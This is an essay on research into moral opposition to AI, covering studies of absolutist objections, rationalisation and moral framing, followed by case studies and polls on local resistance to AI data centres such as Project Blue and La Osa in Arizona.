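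*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of psychological research, describes moral convictions as beliefs that people experience as facts, expect everyone to share and are reluctant to weigh against costs and benefits. People also judge one another by these convictions. In four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries, *A Costly Co-Pilot?* found that people judged someone who completed a task with AI to have worse moral character than someone who did it unaided, apparently because using AI looked like less effort.

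Most Americans don't see AI itself as immoral. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports an early 2025 survey of 1,000 people, in which 39% called AI neither moral nor immoral, 36% leaned towards immoral and 25% towards moral. Only 8% called it extremely immoral.

An objection can be moral and still depend on consequences. A nurse may think it wrong to use a diagnostic tool that misses more tumours in poor patients, but drop her objection once the tool works equally well for everyone. *Consequence insensitivity* is the narrower case of holding a position whatever the benefits or harms turn out to be.

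Many people fall between these positions because they hold a principle but don't think it outweighs everything. Suppose someone accepts a use of AI only if B > H + M, where B is its benefit, H is the expected harm and M is the weight of the principle it violates. If M is zero, only consequences matter, while for an absolutist no benefit is large enough. The people in the drone experiment who preferred a human pilot until the autonomous drone became slightly safer had a small M. Someone with a very large M would refuse every improvement a company could realistically offer, so they would be hard to tell apart from an absolutist.

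### Three statements about genetically modified food

Researchers usually measure consequence insensitivity by asking people whether any consequences would change their minds. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin did this for genetically modified food in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016). They adapted questions that Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca developed in the 1990s to study *protected values*, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof later used three statements of this kind in Germany, in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (2023). The table paraphrases each statement and gives a reason someone who cares about consequences might still agree with it.

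| Property | Statement | How someone who cares about consequences could agree |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence insensitivity | Modified food plants should be prohibited, however great the benefits and small the risks | They don't believe that the risks could be small |
| Quantity insensitivity | Approving them on a limited scale is just as wrong as approving them without limits | They expect limited approval to lead to unlimited approval |
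| Universalism | Approving them would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was right | They think people in that country would be mistaken about the danger |

Scott and his colleagues found that 64% of Americans opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of these opponents wanted it prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. These absolute opponents made up 45% of the whole sample and were more disgusted by the idea of eating the food than other opponents were. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for people's judgements of risk and benefit. The researchers concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not influence many opponents.

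In the German study of 636 people, supporters of the technology received mirror-image statements, such as that it should be allowed however great the risks. Opponents were significantly more absolutist than supporters. This suggests that the statements measure more than a tendency to agree with strong wording, since supporters would otherwise have agreed with their versions just as readily. But the two versions aren't really equivalent, because forbidding a food that might be safe is only overcautious, while allowing one that is certainly dangerous makes little sense to anyone.

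In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged the American findings, arguing that people oppose the food mainly because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. Someone who believes this may agree to a ban "no matter how small the risks" without having seriously imagined small risks. Friis and Riley's survey has the same problem, since respondents may answer without accepting its premises. People also say "no matter what" in everyday speech to show how strongly they feel.

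People who answer sincerely may still change their minds after a little thought. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people became less likely to call their values absolute after being asked to think of counterexamples. An opponent of modified crops, for instance, might hesitate when asked about a crop that would end a famine. The 71% is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of opponents whose position really doesn't depend on consequences.

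### Moral opposition to AI

Inbar, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and other psychologists later applied the same approach to AI. Their working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, contains three surveys, an experiment and an analysis of news headlines.

The researchers first looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, with AI ranking above both, according to a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These results show that journalists often discuss AI in moral terms, but not necessarily that they or their readers think AI is wrong. For example, a headline about criminals who cloned a grandmother's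 voice contains moral language because of what the criminals did.

The surveys of representative samples of Americans covered several applications, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents gave answers indicating all three properties in the table.

"Most" means more than half of an application's opponents, so the number of people involved depends heavily on the application. If most opponents of the most widely opposed application disregard risks and benefits, between 22% and 44% of Americans oppose that use whatever the consequences. For the least opposed, the range would be 3% to 6%. The pattern may not hold for every application. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI,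 but not for the fourth application the researchers studied. The surveys also share the weakness of the food studies, since some opponents may not have believed that AI could be safe or beneficial.

The final study measured behaviour, so its findings are harder to dismiss as a product of strongly worded survey answers. The researchers invited earlier participants back, 75 or 573 days after their surveys, and gave them a grading task in which using AI was to their advantage. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization. (In a typical distribution, about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average.) If people with average scores used AI for 50 of 100 pieces of work, people one standard deviation above them would have used it for 29.

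These participants gave something up, and they had stated their moral views long before the task, so they couldn't have invented those views to justify their choices in it. But moralization may not have been the reason they avoided AI. People who think AI is morally wrong probably also expect it to make more mistakes and have less practice with it, and either would lead them to use it less. Some may also have objected morally to this task in particular, such as by thinking that students deserve a human reader. To show that moralization itself matters, researchers would have to compare people who expect AI to grade equally well but differ in how morally wrong they think it is.

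### One attitude and many uses

Survey answers about different AI applications were also closely related. Someone who was unusually hostile to AI-generated art was likely to be unusually hostile to legal AI too, although the two could harm people in different ways. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few unobserved variables could have produced such correlations. A single variable, or *latent factor*, fitted best, and they interpreted it as a general moral sentiment about AI.

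Other researchers have also found that people's general attitude to AI affects their particular judgements. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three studies, with 804 participants, about AI systems that had detected possible prejudice in politically sensitive settings. Participants' trust in the AI and their view of its fairness seemed to depend on how positive they were about AI in general.

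However, people's judgements also vary widely from one use to another. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using and treating AI, with each person rating 12 of them. On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Differences between the items accounted for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings.

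These results are compatible with a single factor because correlations ignore averages. Suppose three people rate how wrong it is to use AI for two purposes:

| Person | AI that drafts letters | AI that sentences criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 6 |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains every difference between the three people. Yet each of them rates the second use three points worse than the first. We can infer from the factor that Carla is more hostile to AI than Ana, but not that Carla objects to AI in general or ignores what it is used for. She may, for example, be happy for AI to draft her letters.

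The factor does not have to be moral either, since a general distrust of technology companies or a general expectation that AI works badly would also make people's answers about different applications correlate.

To find out what distinguishes acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones, Eriksson and colleagues asked participants whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. The shares of participants who attributed each quality to a use together explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. Risk and benefit had explained almost all of the variance in the German ratings collected by Brauner and colleagues, but they mostly asked about what AI might do, while Eriksson and colleagues asked about what people choose to do with it.

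For uses by organisations, unnaturalness and dishonesty had larger coefficients (−2.62 and −2.27) than risk (−1.64). About 94% of participants called letting AI decide on nuclear launches risky, so removing all of the perceived risk would raise its rating by 0.94 × 1.64, or about 1.5 points, to 2.9. That is still well below the scale's neutral point of 4. Removing the concern about accountability as well would bring it to about 3.5. As with the German formula, this assumes that changing people's perceptions would change their judgements by the amounts calculated here.

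People might also tick "unnatural" because they already find a use unacceptable. To check this, the researchers averaged, for each use, the perceptions of people who found it acceptable with those of people who didn't, so that differences in how many people disapproved could not drive the result. The five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variance, about half as much as before.

A company can address some of these moral concerns. It can label AI-generated messages so that nobody mistakes them for a person's, or name an employee who is responsible for each decision. Neither change makes the AI more accurate, so a company that looks only at error rates may conclude that the opposition is immovable when it has not yet tried to meet the objection. The objection that AI is unnatural is harder to address, since it often seems to be about a machine doing the job at all.

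Moral principles can also be narrow. *Beyond Killer Robots* analysed answers from 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were hardly less supportive of the six uses taken together (β = −0.02), but clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous lethal system (β = −0.17). For most of these people, the principle apparently applied to machines that kill but not to military AI in general.

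People may also object to some uses of AI more than others for reasons that have little to do with morality. A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, described in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, found that people preferred AI to humans only when they thought it was more capable and the task didn't need to be tailored to an individual. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, found that people feared AI in an occupation more when they thought it lacked the psychological traits the job required. A person who believes that a good judge needs compassion, and that AI has none, will expect AI to judge badly, so their objection is about performance even if it sounds like one of principle.

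People's attitudes toward AI in moral matters depend partly on its role. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found a stronger preference for AI when it checked whether people had followed moral rules (an average of 46.9) than when it made moral decisions itself (34.5). Participants who considered the checking role more often mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives. Someone who thinks AI should never make moral decisions may therefore still accept its use in checking whether people follow moral rules.

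### Whether the reasons come first

Early versions of the working paper treated the single factor as evidence that people first have a moral intuition about AI and then look for reasons. A factor model can show which answers tend to occur together, but not whether the intuition came before the reasons, so the case for this order rests mostly on older research about moral judgement.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known argument that people usually reach a moral judgement through a quick, emotional intuition and reason about it afterwards, mainly to justify it, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* uses his account to argue that AI ethicists treat too many developments as moral problems, and repeats his comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client.

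Haidt and two colleagues interviewed students about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In the most famous one, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no ill effects. Most students said this was wrong and gave reasons such as the risk of pregnancy or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons but kept their judgement, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. It looks very much like what happens when a critic of AI loses one argument after another without changing their mind.

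Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman offered a simpler explanation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They asked people whether they believed the story, and many didn't. These people thought the siblings' relationship or feelings would probably suffer, despite what the story said. Others thought that breaking an important social norm was wrong in itself, which is also a reason. Once the researchers set aside everyone who had either kind of reason, hardly anyone who condemned the siblings was left.

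Cillian McHugh and colleagues defended dumbfounding in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), arguing that agreeing with a reason a researcher supplies is different from having judged on that basis. Many participants who endorsed a principle about harm hadn't mentioned it themselves, or didn't apply it consistently to other cases. This is a fair criticism of Royzman's method, but an inability to give a reason is weak evidence that none exists, because people often struggle to put the rules they follow into words. Most native English speakers, for example, can't state the rule for ordering adjectives, yet they notice at once when someone says "a red big car".

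The dispute matters for AI because the surveys of its opponents also depend on participants accepting what a researcher tells them about harm.

### Moving from one objection to the next

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found that people who moralized AI typically justified their opposition in practical terms. The summary on Marginal Revolution goes further and suggests that if someone gives three reasons to oppose AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, the person is probably expressing a feeling rather than reasoning.

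That may be true of some people, but the survey may also have wrongly classified some people with practical objections as moralizers, and they would naturally give practical reasons when asked. The more often supposed moralizers cite practical harms, the more reason there is to doubt that the survey classified them correctly. We would need independent evidence of what drives their judgements to decide between these explanations.

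Switching objections is also weaker evidence of rationalisation than it appears. In the imaginary town, half of the residents hold each of three independent objections, and we assume people who are only rationalising find a new objection 95% of the time. An observer meets a resident who first objected to water, and considers rationalisation and real reasons equally likely. The last column shows how the observer should update that belief if the resident remains opposed.

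| Objections resolved | Still opposed if the reasons are real | Still opposed if rationalising | Observer's belief that the resident is rationalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 75% | 95% | 56% |
| Water and errors | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| Water, errors and jobs | 0% | 86% | 100% |

The first two switches should barely change the observer's mind. The third is decisive only because the observer knows there were no other real objections to hold. There are certainly more than three common objections to AI. If there were five, 75% of residents with real reasons would still be opposed after three had gone, and the observer's belief would rise only to 53%.

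People may also raise objections in an order that doesn't reflect how much they care about each one. A novelist who thinks machine-written fiction is worthless might start with water use because she can cite a number for it and it doesn't sound precious. When a colleague corrects the number, she moves on to the objection she cared about all along. She didn't invent that objection after losing the first argument, although water use was a poor choice to open with.

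A more useful test is whether a person applies the objection elsewhere. Someone who worries about AI's water use should also care about equally large uses of water elsewhere, and should be a little more favourable to an AI service that uses hardly any. If neither is true, water probably wasn't an important reason for their opposition, though they may still have another good one.

### Messages that moralize

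How people argue about a technology can affect how open they are to compromise. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested this in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes; Nonmoral Frames Are Persuasive and De-Moralize Attitudes* (2022). In three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, some participants read moral arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, others read practical arguments such as the financial cost, and a control group read neither.

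Moral and practical arguments both turned people against the technologies. The moral arguments also made people's attitudes more moralized and made them less willing to compromise, in both word and behavior, while the practical arguments made attitudes less moralized. A moral campaign and a practical one could therefore produce equal numbers of opponents, but those persuaded by practical arguments could be much more willing to accept a limited or modified version of the technology.

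In the experiments, a short text could increase or reduce moralization, which suggests that it isn't simply a fixed trait. But the experiments don't show that a company could win over moral critics by talking about costs. Every persuasive message opposed the technology, so the practical ones gave people different reasons to oppose it. A practical message in favour of AI might strike someone with a moral objection as a refusal to listen. The researchers also measured effects soon after people read a text, not after months of arguments with friends and colleagues.

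### Whether principled refusal is reasonable

Inzlicht criticizes moral opposition that ignores consequences. Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), which announced a talk he gave in June, states his view that moralization leads people to ignore evidence, forgo benefits and treat an empirical question as settled. This is a serious criticism of some objections. For example, whether an AI tool detects tumours is an empirical question, and a person who refuses to look at the results can't know the answer.

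Some objections to AI don't depend on how accurate it is. Someone might think, for example, that only a person should sentence another person to prison, because a judge can be ashamed of a bad sentence and has to answer for it to the defendant's face. If defendants are owed that, a more accurate machine doesn't provide it. Similar principles already apply to trials and voting. Most people think a defendant has a right to hear the evidence and answer it, and wouldn't give that up for a secret procedure that convicted fewer innocent people. Most democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes, even though the buyer and seller would both be better off.

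The Vatican has raised objections of principle to AI in religion. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) reports that it has cautioned against putting artefacts in the place of God, and that Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle. When Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", a public backlash led the site to remove the AI's clerical title within two days. Better answers about doctrine would not have satisfied people who objected to presenting a machine as a priest, but removing the title could satisfy some of them. Changing how an AI is presented can therefore sometimes address an objection that does not depend on how well it performs.

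Objections about human dignity often combine a principle with a claim about effects. *Dehumanization risks associated with artificial intelligence use* (Dang and Liu, 2026) reviews evidence that AI can make its users feel less human, or seem less human to other people. Users can feel, for example, that an AI treats them as objects. That feeling is a consequence, and the review discusses ways to reduce it. A better-designed system might satisfy a patient who dislikes feeling like an object, but not one who thinks it is degrading for a machine to decide their treatment, however it feels.

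Some people who say that no benefit would change their minds may be thinking of consequences that the survey left out. Suppose a carpenter believes that people need to be useful to one another, and that a society where machines do all the work would be bad even if everybody were rich. Cheaper and better AI makes this outcome more likely, so each improvement strengthens the objection. The carpenter would appear insensitive to consequences on a scale that mentions only risks and benefits in general, because most people take "benefits" to mean things like accuracy and price.

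A sound principle can lead to a mistaken conclusion when someone applies it to the wrong facts. Someone may oppose an image generator because they think stealing is wrong and believe the generator pastes together stored copies of artists' pictures. Models don't normally work that way, although they can sometimes reproduce images from their training data. A person who learns this can still hold that stealing is wrong, but may decide that the generator doesn't steal, or that it does for another reason, such as the artists' lack of consent. Even an absolutist should therefore care about evidence on what an AI system is and how a company made it.

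Research is mixed on whether moral opponents are poorly informed. Jauernig and colleagues cite a study in which extreme opponents of genetically modified food thought they knew more about it than others but scored lower on a test of genetics. For AI art, the relationship seems to be reversed, judging by the title of Bara (2026), *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI thought its uses more acceptable, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.22). Experience using a tool may well push people's judgements in the opposite direction from knowledge of how companies built it.

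Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a moral rule against AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. How intuitions arise can't settle this alone. Revulsion at slavery was probably intuitive for many abolitionists, and they were right. But strong intuitions about technology have also faded once people saw the results. In a 1969 Harris poll, many Americans considered in vitro fertilisation against God's will, and many of these early objectors probably sounded as certain as opponents of AI companions do now. After the first baby conceived that way was born healthy in 1978, polls found that most Americans approved.

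It also matters whether people apply a principle only to themselves. A patient who refuses to let AI read her scan suffers most of the harm if a doctor misses a tumour that the AI would have found. If she persuades the government to ban the tool, other patients risk the same harm, including some who see nothing wrong with using AI. She may still be justified, as people are when they support a ban on selling organs. But she then owes those patients an argument they could accept without already sharing her conviction, and she has to address the number of tumours the tool would have found.

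## Data centre disputes as a test of concessions

Disputes over where to build data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are useful for studying how people respond to concessions because, unlike most arguments about AI, they leave a public record of objections and offers. A developer usually needs permits, so residents state their objections at public hearings, the developer puts its offers in writing and officials vote. Anyone can then see whether the opponents are satisfied.

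### How many people object, and how many projects stop

In the October 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and even more opposed one in their own community, ABC News reported. Opinion had turned quickly. The first two rows of the table below come from Masley, a writer who thinks many complaints about data centres are mistaken. The July and August figures come from *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026), and the others come from the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) and Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

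| Poll on a data centre nearby | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August 2025 | evenly split | evenly split |
| Heatmap, May 2026 | 21% | 71% |
| University of Virginia, June 2026 | under 20% | 65% |
| Fox News, July 2026 | 30% | 70% |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | about 15% | 75% |
| Public First and ITIF, September 2026 | 26% | 46% |

The last poll appears to show much less opposition than the rest, but 28% of its respondents took neither side, while Fox counted everyone as for or against. A poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, also found that opponents were not yet a majority, but 49% of its respondents backed a temporary ban on construction, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

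Opponents of data centres often succeed in blocking or delaying them. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. In the next three months, the total was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The latest count, by another firm, Relae, covers only projects that were stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. The earlier counts can't be combined with Relae's to show a trend, because they include delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

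### How large the harms are

In March 2026 Gallup asked people who opposed an AI data centre in their area to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned local resources such as water and power, 22% quality of life, 20% the cost of living, 16% pollution and 14% the local economy, while 14% expressed generally negative views of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). These shares add up to 136% because many people gave more than one reason. Residents at hearings also complain about noise, lost land, tax breaks and secrecy.

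Water use is probably the most exaggerated of these harms at the national level. Fortune (2026) reports that American data centres consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. That is about a gallon a week for each American. By 2030, AI's demand could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million people, or 2% to 3% of the population. But a single large site can strain a small town's water supply or a desert aquifer, and critics point out that a big enough campus can do so even with efficient cooling.

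The worry about electricity is better founded. Data centres use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and could use 12% by 2028. Fortune cites estimates that they will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, the bill would rise by 3% to 15%. Large centres also need new substations and transmission lines. According to TechSpot, all customers on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers much of the eastern United States, have often shared the cost of upgrades needed for data centres.

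Some of the figures people cite about data centres are wrong. According to Masley, the widely repeated claim that data centres raise electricity bills by 267% comes from a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. Residents who learn that this figure is false still have a real complaint about their bills.

National figures for noise, light and lost land aren't useful, because these harms depend on how close the nearest house is and what stood on the site before. The effect on public finances depends on the deal with the developer. *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres help to pay for schools in Virginia. A county that waives the taxes to attract a developer may get little. Secrecy deprives people of a say in the decision, and no engineering change can make up for that.

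Fixing one of these harms can make another worse. Air cooling saves water but generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. A centre that generates its own power spares other customers some grid costs, but it pollutes the air nearby if it burns gas. Someone who objects first to a project's water use and then to its power plant may be responding to changes in the plans.

### Project Blue gets a new cooling system

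In June 2025 the Pima County Board of Supervisors voted to sell 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona, to Beale Infrastructure, the developer of a data centre project called Project Blue. The plan depended on Tucson annexing the land and supplying the water, AZ Luminaria (2025) reported. Beale wanted drinking-quality water for the first two years, according to This Is Tucson. Hundreds of residents attended meetings about the project, many with protest signs, and in August the city council ended the annexation talks while a large crowd cheered.

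Beale Infrastructure returned in September with a design that replaced water-consuming cooling with air cooling and a closed loop, which recirculates a small amount of water. The company said the centre would consume no other water for industrial cooling. Amazon, reportedly the intended customer, then pulled out because it found the new technology unacceptable, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*. If that is right, Beale lost its intended customer by making the concession, which makes it hard to dismiss as public relations.

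The main opposition group, the No Desert Data Center Coalition, remained opposed. It complained that Tucson had rejected the project but that Beale and the local electricity company "aren’t taking no for an answer", AZ Luminaria reported. Beale presented the new design as a response to residents, but because it needed no city water, it no longer needed the city's consent, and the only vote residents had won could no longer block the project.

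The coalition turned to the project's power contract. Its members urged the county supervisors to stop it, according to KGUN 9's *Desert data center a done deal?*, and opponents travelled to Phoenix to argue against it before the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. The commission approved the contract four to one in December 2025, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). AZ Luminaria reported that construction had begun by April 2026.

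Some of Beale's promises are more binding than others. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who supported the project, wanted the company to formalise its commitments on air cooling, renewable energy and workforce training before the land sale closed. Beale was willing to do so "to the extent that state law allows it". The water promise is fairly safe even without a contract, because the city isn't supplying water for cooling and a meter would reveal heavy use. The energy promise is looser. Beale's November news release commits the company only to "pursue" 100% renewable energy, so it could fall short of 100% without breaking the promise.

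Officials accepted Project Blue after changes, but its organised opponents did not. The best explanation is that they were excluded from the decision and had an objection about electricity that the new design may have strengthened. Their continued opposition doesn't show that water was a pretext. Nobody counted the residents who objected only to the water, heard about the new cooling system and stayed at home. The people who attend public meetings are those who are still angry, so the meetings are a poor guide to how many people a concession has satisfied.

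### La Osa offers more and loses

The developer of La Osa, in neighbouring Pinal County, offered more concessions and still lost. Its first plan had up to 59 data centre buildings. The developer cut that to 11, capped fresh water use at 600 acre-feet a year and promised to pay for the energy infrastructure, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Opponents kept raising the same concerns, including groundwater, air quality, noise, wildlife and the industrialisation of desert beside a national monument. In August 2026 the county supervisors rejected the rezoning by four to one, although their planning commission had earlier recommended approval.

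The revised La Osa plan cut the project by 80%, but the remaining fifth was still huge. Its water cap of 600 acre-feet a year is about 196 million gallons, as much as 1,800 households would use at 300 gallons a day each. The plan also included a 500-megawatt gas plant. A neighbour who feared for the aquifer and the air could believe everything in the proposal and still find both fears only partly answered. These unmet objections mostly explain the opposition to La Osa, so there is no need to look for a hidden objection.

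The two Arizona projects also differ in who could refuse them. The Pinal supervisors had to approve the rezoning before anyone could build. Beale could redesign its project so that it no longer needed the Tucson council's approval. The project that better addressed concerns about water went ahead and the other didn't, but that may have depended more on who had a veto than on how satisfied people were.

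Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, Fortune reported. Any concessions the developer makes later on noise or water cannot address the complaint that the vote didn't count.

Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico is a clearer case of distrust. Oracle, the software company behind the project, overhauled its power plan in 2026 after residents asked about air quality, water and their bills. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (Robin, 2026), the company acknowledges that people also keep asking why they should believe anything it says now that its story has changed, and it calls this a fair question. The question is fair because a revised plan, even if it is better, shows residents that the earlier assurances were not final.

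Some towns do approve data centres. Jay, Maine, approved one at a mill, according to Caltech's science and policy centre. A mill site is already industrial, so building there takes no desert or farmland, and a town that has lost its main employer has more reason to want a new taxpayer.

### Pledges made in 2026

Nearly everything developers offered in these disputes was a promise, because residents have to decide before the data centre is built, when nobody can measure its water use, for example. These cases therefore test how people react to promises more often than how they react to addressed objections, and promises are worth more if someone can enforce them.

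The best-known promise of 2026 is the "ratepayer protection pledge", which President Trump had technology companies, utilities and state governors sign. It commits AI companies to "pay their own way" for electricity, but it came too late to prevent higher costs in PJM's area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. Oregon went further with a law that makes sites using 20 megawatts or more pay their own share. The state's largest electricity provider has since raised data centres' bills by 30%. For an Oregonian who objected only to subsidising data centres, the law comes much closer than the pledge to addressing that objection.

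Texas's governor issued standards requiring data centres to protect the grid, conserve water and not pass costs on to families, and in August 2026 he announced that OpenAI had committed to comply. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on data centre construction, the first by any state, according to a WIRED post reproduced in Drudge Retort's *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). The pause gives the state time to set terms before developers build more, but it doesn't reduce the harm from data centres already running.

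### Polls that seem to show concessions working

Several polls have examined how such pledges would affect public support, and people often misread the results. In February 2026 Echelon Insights asked 1,002 voters how their opinion of data centres would change if the developer promised to pay the full cost of its electricity, invest in the grid, replenish more water than it used, fund job training or forgo special tax breaks. Davis's column *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, which a data centre company helps to fund, reports that support "rarely falls below 50%" in almost any group. But Echelon asked whether each promise would change voters' opinion, not whether they would then support the project.

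Suppose 35 of 100 voters support a data centre. The developer promises to pay for its own power, and all 35 supporters and 25 opponents say this makes them more favourable to the project. A pollster can report that the promise improves the opinion of 60% of voters, but if the 25 opponents would still vote against the project, support remains at 35%.

Masley made this mistake. He cited a survey as showing that support rose by 31 points when voters learned that a centre would recycle its water. A reader pointed out that 31% was the share of people who had become more supportive, and Masley withdrew the claim. The Rainey Center used a similar question to test eight arguments in favour of data centres. The argument that new centres bring their own power and recycle their water did best, with a net score of 37%. This result ranks the arguments but doesn't measure how many opponents any of them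 would convert.

The same problem affects Davis's comparison between AI data centres and others. He reports that 49% of Republicans support a data centre but only 24% support one used for AI. The second figure seems to be the share who would be *more likely* to support a centre if they knew it trained AI models. A Republican who already supports the centre and doesn't care whether it trains AI counts in the first figure but not in the second, so the difference is weak evidence of hostility to AI.

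*Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (Global Strategy Group, 2026), a poll sponsored by the campaign group Climate Power, found voters receptive to local data centres that run on wind and solar power. Climate Power wanted decision-makers to choose clean energy, so it had an interest in that result.

A German experiment avoids some of these problems. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used a conjoint design, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal to measure how much each affects people's choices. Germans cared about the source of energy and about price rises. They also strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial increase in electricity prices. Some of the resistance evidently concerns who runs the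 centre, so an American company could satisfy every environmental demand and still face it. However, Germans who prefer a European operator may be concerned about foreign control over their data rather than the company's honesty.

*The Data Center Fight Is a Proxy War* reports that about 90% of the opponents asked would still refuse a data centre that produced its own power, had no outdoor lighting, made no noise and used no water. The writer concludes that the dispute isn't really about water or noise. However, the sample was small and informal, and the question didn't mention bills, taxes, jobs or the loss of open land. "Produced its own power" could also mean a gas plant nearby, and some people must have doubted that a silent, waterless data centre was possible. As in the imaginary town with three objections, these remaining concerns could explain the refusals without any objection to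 AI.

The University of Virginia's June survey suggests that opponents usually have several objections. Close to 80% of them said they were influenced by all five factors that researchers listed: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. People can easily agree that everything on a list matters, so this probably overstates how many reasons each person would have given unprompted.

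### The price of agreement

The same survey asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million or refused any amount. People with higher incomes asked for more, with a median of $50,000 among those with household incomes over $150,000.

These answers suggest that most people who resist a local centre would accept one for enough money, at least in a survey. About 83% of the sample (2,642 of roughly 3,200 people) did not support a local centre. If a $10,000 rebate won over half of them, support would rise from about 17% to nearly 60%. The researchers estimate that the rebate would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. That is 1.5% of the price of the $16 billion project in Saline, so a developer could conceivably afford it.

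Real residents might react differently. The Swiss survey on nuclear waste found that offering money can make people less willing to accept a burden. The question here also encouraged people to negotiate, so some may have asked for more than the minimum they would accept. It also grouped people who had no opinion with opponents, and those without an opinion are presumably cheaper to persuade.

The 22%, who make up about 18% of all adults, probably include some people with a principled objection to AI. Others may fear for their health, or expect their house to lose more value than any plausible rebate would cover. A farmer who doesn't want to leave the family's land might refuse a million dollars for it whether the buyer planned a data centre or a reservoir.

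### Warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

Researchers can compare data centres with other large developments to find out how much of the opposition concerns AI. In November 2025, a YouGov survey asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of project and scored their answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centres 0.51 and petrochemical facilities 0.37, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Americans at the time regarded data centres much as they regarded other heavy industry, and nearly two-thirds expected a data centre to bring long-term jobs.

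The survey also found that people's expectations about quality of life were nearly three times as important for their support as anything else measured, including electricity prices. This is less informative than it sounds because "quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, jobs and pollution, so asking about it is close to asking whether the project would be good or bad overall. But it explains why a promise about electricity bills alone may win less support than the company expects.

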